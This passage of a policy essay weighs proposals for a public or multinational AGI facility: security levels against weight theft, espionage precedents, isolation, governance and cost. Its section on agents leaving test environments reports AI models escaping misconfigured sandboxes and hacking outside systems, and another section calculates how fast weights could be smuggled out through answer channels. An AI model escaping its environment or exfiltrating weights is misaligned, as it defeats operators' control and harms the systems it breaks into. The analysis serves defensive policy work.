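That reason applies to AI better than the red light does. Staff who train models themselves would learn early that a smaller cluster had become dangerous, and could advise governments to lower the cap. A licensing inspector who depends on the companies for information might not find out until much later. Members with engineers inside a shared site would also know far more about what its chips were doing than an inspector visiting a company would. But lowering the cap adds thousands of small clusters to the search, and the facility's engineers would be no better than anyone else at finding them.

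## Whether models are safer from theft and escape

A cap on cluster size makes it hard for outsiders to train a powerful model, but a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimates that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a 2-terabyte model. Scher and colleagues' limit is 16 chips, but a thief could compress the weights to fit. Miotti's *A Narrow Path* allows private clusters of up to about 10,000 H100s, which could hold 400 copies of the model.

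An adversary can steal a model, but a model can also cause harm without an adversary by acting outside the environment its operators set up for it, which is what people usually mean by "escape". A public facility might guard against one of these dangers and do little about the other.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. Belfield uses these levels in his licensing scheme.

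| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Few people with access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
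| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, nobody left unsupervised, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

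On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report in August had called states using novel attacks "out of scope" for its safeguards and said that no other frontier developer could stop them either. The companies' exact security level is therefore in dispute, but it is undisputed that neither could stop a determined state.

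Attackers are also getting better tools. In September, bug hunters used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

### One target or several

In their Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who have doubts about a single Western project, give reasons it might be safer from theft. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and probably the best protection the government can offer.

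A simple calculation shows how much the number of targets matters. If three companies each had a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights in a year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one theft would be:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If three companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 per cent, and a single facility would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. But the companies' risks are not really independent, because a spy agency that found a flaw in software all three used could steal from all of them. In the extreme case, where either all three are robbed or none is, the chance of at least one theft is 10 per cent, and a single facility would be safer only if its risk were below 10 per cent.

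Hadshar and Davidson expect a central project to provoke stronger attacks. It might also provoke them earlier, before the defences were ready. Merging projects would reduce the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings grows with total size, so a project much larger than the companies it replaced could have more to defend than they did. This matters for "Intelsat for AGI", since MacAskill would fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

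They conclude that the weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would want them more, and they don't know which effect is larger. They think the answer depends on the thief. A single project should reduce the number of groups capable of stealing a model, and terrorists and weaker states would probably lose that ability. China would be among the last to lose it and would have the strongest reason to try harder. The case for a central facility is therefore stronger if the goal is to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than if it is to protect a lead over China.

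### The Manhattan Project's secrets

In support of MAGIC's security plan, Hausenloy and colleagues write that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military did keep it secret from the American public and, as far as anyone knows, from Germany, but not from the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British scientific mission. He worked on the plutonium bomb and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an American machinist, also passed on information, without knowing about Fuchs. When Harry Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949,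 closely copied the American design. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, and nobody ever prosecuted Hall.

Most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers learned little about it, and the majority built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford without knowing what the plants were for. Los Alamos was more open because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there discuss one another's problems. That helped them solve the hardest ones, but it also gave the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs more information to pass on. Scientists at the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would work in separate compartments, so they would lose some of this exchange.

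Fuchs's case counts especially against an international facility, where each member would have to rely on the others to vet their own citizens. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had accepted Britain's word that Fuchs was safe. British officials had discounted a 1934 report from the German consulate in Bristol that described him as a communist. In a shared AI facility, some members' security services might themselves place spies.

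A stolen model would also be more useful than a stolen bomb design. Soviet engineers had a stolen design but still had to build reactors and make plutonium, which took them until 1949. According to RAND, someone with a model's weights needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it.

Governments have lost secrets from much better protected systems. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. In 2016 a CIA software engineer, Joshua Schulte, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and gave it to WikiLeaks. An internal review found that he had taken as much as 34 terabytes, 17 times the size of the 2-terabyte model. The CIA learned of the theft when WikiLeaks began publishing the files nearly a year later.

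Classified networks may be even weaker against AI. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that an Anthropic model had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. The break-ins happened during authorised testing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), and the NSA declined to comment. Moving weights from a company's network to a government one would not by itself make them safe.

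### Staff from many countries

Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people or fewer had access to them. Others thought a limit that small was unnecessary or impractical. If the stricter experts are right, the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI could each have three people with access, 27 in all, but a world body with a hundred members could not give access to even one person from each.

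The US government already worries about foreigners merely using these models. The Associated Press reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by switching them off for every customer. Foreign engineers inside a shared facility would have far deeper access than customers do.

Limiting access to the weights does less to protect research ideas, which matter more if better algorithms account for much of AI's progress. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that people can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation or learn them by glimpsing a screen. A scientist who went home with such an idea could help a government train a stronger model within the compute limit, and searching people as they leave the facility would not detect it.

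Staffing a facility from several countries can protect against theft by one member, but not by outsiders. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), by a task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories, would require two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected information. If the two always came from different countries, a member government that wanted to steal a model would have to recruit a foreigner as well as its own citizen. The off-switches and shared keys that members would want as a check on the host also give hackers more to attack.

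Outside workers can also gain unauthorized access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, outside their assigned work. They had access for about two weeks but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A public facility would have to bring such work on site or vet the people who did it elsewhere.

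### Agents that left their test environments

Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

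Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computers during tests of their hacking skills. The company had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards for the tests, and an outside firm had set up the test environment wrongly, which let the models reach the internet. Nobody had stolen the models, and they did not need to copy themselves to do damage.

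A public body has had a similar accident. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, again with the safeguards off. The incident shows that having no shareholders is not enough to prevent such accidents, though a single case cannot show whether public bodies are more or less careful than companies.

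These incidents also give less reason to expect that an operator will notice problems in advance. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules, to test whether it will break them. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in how companies monitor their agents. A public operator using the same tests would, at first, miss the same problems.

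A single exclusive facility would leave fewer places where a mistake with the most capable models could happen, because each company that tests an agent has to build a test environment and can build it badly. But if the facility made a mistake, other laboratories might not have a model strong enough to help contain the damage.

### What isolation protects and what it costs

MAGIC would keep its machines off the internet. In Anthropic's incidents, a wrong setting was enough to let the models out, but changing a setting can't connect a computer that has no cable or radio link to the outside. Isolation would also stop a model from sending its weights elsewhere, which helps against thieves too. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of disloyal insider and expect defences against it to overlap heavily with those against foreign states.

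Disconnecting a facility from outside networks does not keep out harmful software or data that people carry in. The Stuxnet software that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010 attacked machines with no internet connection, probably through removable drives. An AI facility would need a steady supply of outside data for training, and someone could plant instructions in that data that corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all such data in a separate area until it passes screening, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect skilled tampering.

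Isolation also makes it harder to train a model across several sites. Under the same draft standard, the machines that work directly with the weights must all be in one building, and any large transfer to another building must go on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may rule out training one model across distant sites. MacAskill wants half of his project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, so at this level of security the two halves might have to train separate models. MAGIC's fallback, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would have the same problem.

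The largest cost falls on users. Whatever the model writes for them has to leave the building, and a channel that can carry answers can also carry weights:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

The figures below are for a 2-terabyte model that sends each user 200 characters a second, about as fast as current chatbots write.

| Users served at once | Data leaving per second | Time to copy the weights |
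|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years |
| 5,000 | 1 megabyte | 23 days |
| 1 million | 200 megabytes | 2.8 hours |

These times are minimums, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary answers and take up the whole channel. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that both could be right, depending on how many people the model serves. A facility that released only scientific discoveries, as MAGIC would at first, could work with a very slow connection. Belfield and MacAskill want member countries to use the models remotely, which a very slow connection would not allow. Under Belfield's other option, licensed organisations would receive the weights, which would then be only as safe as the least secure of those organisations.

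### What mandatory standards could do instead

Governments could order companies to reach SL4 or SL5 while leaving them in private hands. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Hadshar and Davidson make a similar point about security at several projects, and add that research could make security cheaper for all of them.

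Companies lack some powers that governments have. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to catch agents of the strongest states, and suggest classified contracts or new legal authority to fill the gap. But neither requires the government to own the cluster. Private companies already build secret weapons with government-cleared staff, and contractors run Los Alamos. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, and the resulting methods could protect a company's cluster as well as a state's.

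Public and private clusters would both have little time to become secure. The task force behind the draft standard wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they must plan secure buildings and chips years ahead. Either a new public site or a company's next data centre could have these features from the start. Several proposals for a public facility would instead take over existing clusters, along with their weaknesses.

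Public operation would mainly change the operator's incentives. A company that cut its best model off from the internet would give up most of the revenue from it, and would press the regulator for exceptions. A state laboratory funded by parliament could accept that loss. The difference may shrink as AI improves. Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories close to automating AI research to gain more from using their models internally than from selling them, which would give companies their own reasons to isolate their best models.

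If a model escapes, a licensed company may be easier to hold to account than a secret state laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the European Commission's first attempt to apply its AI law to such cases, and Stanciuc reports that fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales. A secret state laboratory would have no sales on which to base a fine, and might not tell foreign regulators that an agent had escaped. The European law may also have a gap, since some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. Closing the gap would take an amendment that applied security rules from the start of training, before anything is sold.

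## Who controls the facility, and by what right

Tight security protects a model from theft, but it also leaves the people inside the facility with sole use of it. Their right to exclusive use could rest on the consent of the people affected, on the operator answering to somebody who can question its decisions and remove it, or on the operator sharing the benefits fairly. Belfield's ranking of AI projects combines wide acceptance and broad sharing into one property, but an operator can easily have one without the other.

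| Owner | Who consents | Who can remove the operator | Who benefits by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Shareholders and customers | Shareholders, or a government using law or force | Shareholders and users |
| State | Its own voters, through elections | Voters, the legislature and the courts | Its citizens |
| Alliance | Voters in each member country, through their governments | Member governments, by vote | Members, according to their shares |
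| World body | Most governments, some of them unelected | Member states, often subject to vetoes | All members, if the rules provide for it |

Companies do best on the third test. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026. But Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits. Austin wants any system of control to be at least representative, transparent and accountable.

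An elected government has a better claim, although electing a government does not mean agreeing to everything it does with AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls this year in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An elected operator could therefore race against its own voters' wishes. The polls asked about pace, and each worded the question differently, so they do not show that Americans want the state to run the clusters.

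The American government's record as an overseer is also mixed. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), a critic of the administration, notes that it has twice renamed its AI testing centre, which remains inside the Commerce Department.

A world body would represent the most governments, but ordinary people would have little influence over it. The United Nations is choosing a successor to António Guterres as secretary-general, and in April four candidates answered questions in live broadcasts. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock's remark that the choice will show whether the UN truly represents more than eight billion people. The public has no vote. The Security Council recommends one name to the General Assembly, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a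 candidate.

### Why the first project might govern

These questions would matter much more if the facility's owner gained the powers of a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how that could happen. Whoever builds a controllable AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own board final authority. If the AGI then designed much better successors very quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from developing similar systems. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

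Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how much the project still needs from outsiders. Bottlenecks could slow progress, or competitors could soon catch up. Kornbluh cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now does more of the work. That speedup is far smaller than the explosion in the scenario, but it is a step toward it.

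People are already asking who should write an AI's instructions. Landemore complains that a small team at Anthropic, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the constitution the company published in January. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council.

A company is the least likely to end up governing, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. Nobody has that power over a state project, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts unless the project shared its model weights. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten.

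Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies if this scenario is a serious possibility, because the other members could resist a government that turned authoritarian. It does not claim that a coalition is best all things considered. A coalition replaces some external checks with internal ones, so its members must be able to stop one another.

### What a single project takes away

In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the fullest case that a single AGI project would concentrate power. They were writing about a merger of the Western AGI projects, which is less restrictive than a worldwide ban on private clusters.

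Rival laboratories employ people who understand the technology and gain from exposing a competitor's misconduct. Merging the laboratories into one project would leave fewer such people outside it, so an insider could more easily train a model that appears to serve the public but secretly serves one leader.

The public would also have worse access to AI. A company that holds back its best model loses customers to one that doesn't, so competitors tend to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. A monopoly could keep its strongest systems for itself, leaving everyone else less able to improve their own lives or resist the people who run the facility.

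The project would also work more closely with the government. A president has limited attention and could supervise one project more closely than five. The project would gain the government's resources, and the two would become less independent of each other. David Sacks expressed a version of this worry when he warned about a central government AI.

The designers of a single project could write rules to prevent all this. The rules could require it to disclose its models' abilities and risks, forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and let many firms adapt and sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that these would be policies that the project could drop. A private laboratory that stops selling good models loses money to its rivals, whereas a monopoly that cancels its own safeguards might lose nothing. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project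 from ignoring the rules once it became powerful enough.

Their best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", because it would raise the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship and leave fewer people to shape the future. They hold this view loosely. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think the number of projects matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well.

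Hadshar and Davidson also list what could prove them wrong. Governments might be able to secure one project but not several, or might fail to regulate competing companies. Somebody might design a single project with reliable limits. The danger from AI itself might also outweigh the danger from the people who control it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do.

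Whether centralising reduces the overall risk depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control without it. Suppose centralising removed a fifth of that risk but added 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. If the risk of losing control started at 10 per cent, centralising would cut it by 2 points while adding 5 to the risk of dictatorship. If it started at 50 per cent, centralising would cut it by 10 points. The two effects balance at 25 per cent. These figures are invented, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralising would cut the risk of losing control by much, because they expect China to respond by racing harder.

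MAGIC's worldwide ban would remove the race with China, which is the main reason given for doubting the safety benefit. It would also remove the last independent laboratory that could expose abuse or offer people an alternative.

Having several private projects would not guarantee that power stays spread out, because one company could pull far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight, cheap public access to models just behind the best, and a duty for the leader to sell rival projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute means FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. Rivals would be about a year behind if the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, and six months behind if it grew a hundredfold, so the rule would tighten as progress sped up. But each sale would give thieves another place to steal the weights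 from.

They reject the argument that a merger is coming anyway. Rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but if AGI brought in three times what it cost to train, three projects could split the revenue and each still cover its training costs. Governments can also get involved through defence contracts without owning the projects.

### Whether allies can restrain the strongest member

Defenders of a shared facility reply that a coalition gives several governments the power to stop an abuse. For example, suppose each of nine member governments has a 10 per cent chance of coming under a leader who would misuse the project. A national project run by one of them would then have a 10 per cent risk of misuse. If misuse needed the agreement of five members, and the chances were independent, the risk would fall below 0.1 per cent.

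Members that depend on the strongest one would not act independently. If each of the other eight went along with an abusive leader of the strongest member half the time, at least four would do so in about 64 per cent of cases, and the total risk would be about 6 per cent. The coalition would still reduce the risk, but by much less than if its members were independent. If the strongest member could pass ordinary decisions alone, as the United States could with its 52 per cent under MacAskill's plan, the risk from those decisions would stay at 10 per cent.

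Under the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. When senior American senators learned in 1947 that Britain had this veto, they wanted it removed. Britain needed American aid to rebuild, so in January 1948 it gave up the veto in return for a promise of technical information, little of which arrived.

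The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for sharing the work, is a more recent example. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system that American officials feared would gather data on the jet. The reason may have been good, but the episode shows how easily the leading partner can remove another. American officials found new suppliers for the Turkish parts within a few years.

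Nobody could replace ASML's chipmaking machines that quickly, which gives the Netherlands much more leverage than Turkey had. But the Dutch have used that leverage partly on Washington's behalf, by refusing since 2019 to let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. European governments also start from a weak position because Europe has 5 per cent of the world's compute, according to a forecast that Landemore cites.

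Intelsat is a better precedent for allies. The United States accepted a lower share of the votes in 1973, even though the other members still relied on its rockets. It did so because it wanted them to stay and could expect them to build their own satellites and launchers. Allies could constrain an AI project as long as the strongest member needed their machines, money or researchers. If AGI let that member replace these itself, the allies would lose their influence when they most needed it. A coalition therefore needs safeguards that work without the strongest member's cooperation, and would have to test them before the project succeeded.

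### A project confined to pre-training

Another way to limit the operator is to narrow its job. Developers usually start with pre-training, until recently the larger stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, they use reinforcement learning and other methods to make the model useful. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would be allowed only to pre-train models and test their safety. It would then have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which the companies would adapt and sell to the public.

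In a fuller version of the idea, more than five companies would do this work, and the law would ban the project from every other activity. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend the profits on politics. The companies would compete on price and quality, and nobody in the West would race to pre-train a larger model.

The split's weakness is that it leaves post-training to companies, and post-training can add a great deal of ability, as it did for Claude Sonnet. If it keeps adding dangerous abilities, the companies would race at that stage instead. Regulators would then need to license the companies' work as well, which would bring back much of the regime the central project was meant to simplify.

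The companies would also need somewhere to do their work. If they received the weights, each company would become a target for thieves. If they worked remotely on the project's cluster, the project could monitor their work and cut off their access. A cap on private clusters would push them toward using the project's cluster, because reinforcement learning and serving millions of users both take thousands of chips.

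The project's power to use its own models is the hardest to remove. To test whether a model can automate AI research, the staff would have to post-train it as a research agent. They would have that agent before anyone else did and could be tempted to use it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch what the project did internally, even if it sold nothing.

Governments have confined a monopoly to one line of business before. In 1956 a settlement with the US Justice Department barred the telephone company AT&T from most other industries and made it license its existing patents. The settlement lasted more than 25 years, until the government broke up the company. AT&T was a private company, and the prosecutors and court it faced were independent of it. A state that ran the pre-training project would be enforcing the limits on itself, so a private contractor or an international operator might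 be easier to confine.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A different approach would let ordinary people decide how fast AI should advance. In 2023, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Andrew Sorota called in *Fortune* for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues more broadly that new methods of collective decision-making could let societies steer AI through democratic processes as well as through their governments. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the pace of frontier AI development (Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

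They compare the race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "stag hunt". If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Each would rather have the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. Similarly, laboratories and countries might prefer a shared slowdown to a lead that could ruin everyone, but race because they don't trust each other.

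In an invented example, a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence. But if racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 5, racing would be the better choice however much the two trusted each other. Trump's remark that the winner of AI "wins" suggests that he sees the race this way. If so, an assembly would have to change his view as well as reassure him that the rival would slow down.

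The number of developers matters too. A developer does better to slow down if its only rival is 90 per cent likely to do the same. With five rivals, each 90 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do so falls to 59 per cent, and the developer does better to race. Merging laboratories into a few facilities would make trust easier to establish, though Landemore and Tang argue that nobody needs to place AI under a single world power.

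Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires verification and a witness every side believes. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit independent evaluators, but evaluators hired by the laboratories and using the laboratories' own risk limits cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

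Citizens are well placed to judge how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* calls assemblies exceptionally well suited to this task, and points out that the task doesn't usually require them to diagnose a technical emergency. An assembly could set how confident a facility must be that a larger run is safe before starting it, and evaluators could then judge whether the facility had met that standard.

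The choice of assembly members would be contentious. A thousand people drawn in proportion to the world's population would include about 40 Americans, 170 Chinese and 180 Indians. Washington would be unlikely to let that group set the pace of its leading industry, and Beijing might punish Chinese members who spoke against its policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more generally to research that concentrates on temporary, randomly chosen assemblies, and favours studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly that disbanded after reporting could not check whether a facility followed its report.

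Assemblies can also be slow. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020. Even under Amodei's 90-day wait, two generations of AI could appear in a period that long if each took 30 days to build. To address this, Landemore's August essay proposes that AI companies first consult people through their chatbots, a step that could produce a draft within months. Online debates would follow, then national assemblies and finally a global one convened by the UN.

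Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, which shows that a large consultation can be quick. But Claude users are not a fair sample of humanity. Landemore also cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Chatbots that summarised the answers could understate the differences of opinion the organisers wanted to hear. AI companies would also control the first stage of a process meant to restrain them.

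The largest difficulty is getting governments to act on an assembly's decisions. Landemore accepts that no court could enforce them, and compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a change in the law because the government put the question to a referendum, while French politicians weakened or dropped many of the climate convention's proposals.

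An assembly could have more power over a public facility than over scattered companies. The facility's charter could forbid any larger training run without the assembly's approval, and each government could hold a key that it would use only after the assembly voted to approve the run. The assembly could then block larger runs but not operate the facility, and governments could still amend the charter or ignore it.

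### What excluded countries could claim

Most people would live outside any alliance. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population. Forethought defends the exclusion partly by comparing how many people are represented. Going from one ruler to a project representing a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, while extending a large coalition to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable way to measure the range of moral views with some influence, but it does not replace the consent of the seven billion people left out, who would have to live with the results.

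The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project. A world democracy might therefore choose authoritarian rule. But people answered about their own countries, and excluding a country also excludes everyone there who prefers democracy.

Members would also have to decide how to weight votes. One vote per country would give each person in about a hundred small states at least a hundred times as much voting power as each American. One vote per person would reward a country that could multiply its population, which Forethought thinks AI might make possible through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Forethought prefers fixed, weighted votes, though these could become badly out of proportion over time.

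Forethought argues, on both moral and practical grounds, that excluded countries should receive major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. The practical reason is that a government expecting the project to rule it might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

Equity alone would give most people little. If the organisation in MacAskill's plan made $1 trillion a year in profit, the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would come to about $12 for each person on Earth. The US share would come to about $1,500 for each American. Americans would have paid for most of the project, but people elsewhere would have borne the same risk of catastrophe without choosing it. Cheap access to the models could be worth much more to them than the dividend.

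That access would have to survive an emergency in the host country. In 2021 COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries with Covid-19 vaccines, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India. When infections surged there, the Indian government held back exports for months. Anthropic's customers also abruptly lost its two newest models after the American order of June 2026. Guaranteeing access would require data centres in several regions and a rule barring any single government from interrupting the service.

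Promises about sovereignty are even harder to guarantee. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Excluded states would have even less protection against an AI project that no other power could match. Under MacAskill's draft, the project's members would also judge who had lost good standing.

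The most reliable benefits would be ones the project could not take back. It could publish its medical discoveries, pay for power stations and laboratories abroad, and release the weights of older models once evaluators judged them safe. A country with those weights would not have to trust the project to keep sharing the model. But the project could not recall the weights if someone later found a dangerous use that the evaluators had missed.

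## Whether public bodies can build, pay for and run the clusters

Companies own most of the largest AI clusters because they have spent far more than any public AI programme. Much of that money pays for things other than training, however, and a public facility would not have to outspend companies that the law barred from running large clusters.

### What a leading laboratory would cost

In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, costed a European laboratory for the Centre for Future Generations. It would have 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI processors, on no more than five campuses. They wanted it to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, and put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their central estimate breaks down as follows:

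| Item | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| Superchips | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Links between chips | 5 |
| 3,000 staff at €500,000 a year each | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 1.5 |
| Other running costs | 1 |
| Total | 31.5 |

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That makes $740 billion. At the exchange rate in the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the European plan comes to:

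€30–35 billion ÷ 3 years = €10–11.7 billion a year, or $11.4–13.3 billion

The four companies would therefore spend 56 to 65 times as much in a year. The ratio rises to about 80 if the European figure excludes salaries, electricity and other running costs, which capital spending does not cover.

But the $740 billion also pays for Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud servers, land, and the machines that answer users' questions. The companies do not publish the share that goes to training. If it were a tenth, they would still spend about six times as much as the European laboratory. The two amounts would be equal only if the share were less than 2 per cent.

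One laboratory also doesn't need to match four companies at once. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that the world's leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Juijn and colleagues budget about $28 billion for chips, links and buildings. Each of their five campuses would have roughly the computing power of 200,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. So a group of rich governments could afford to train a frontier model, but the experiments behind it and serving it to a billion people would cost far more.

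### What Europe has built

Europe's public supercomputers are part of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which pools money from the EU and 35 countries. *Compute for Good* gives its budget for 2021 to 2027 as about €7 billion. The EU pays around €3 billion, the participating countries together pay about the same, and private members pay most of the rest. By Juijn and colleagues' count, EuroHPC's eight machines had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million.

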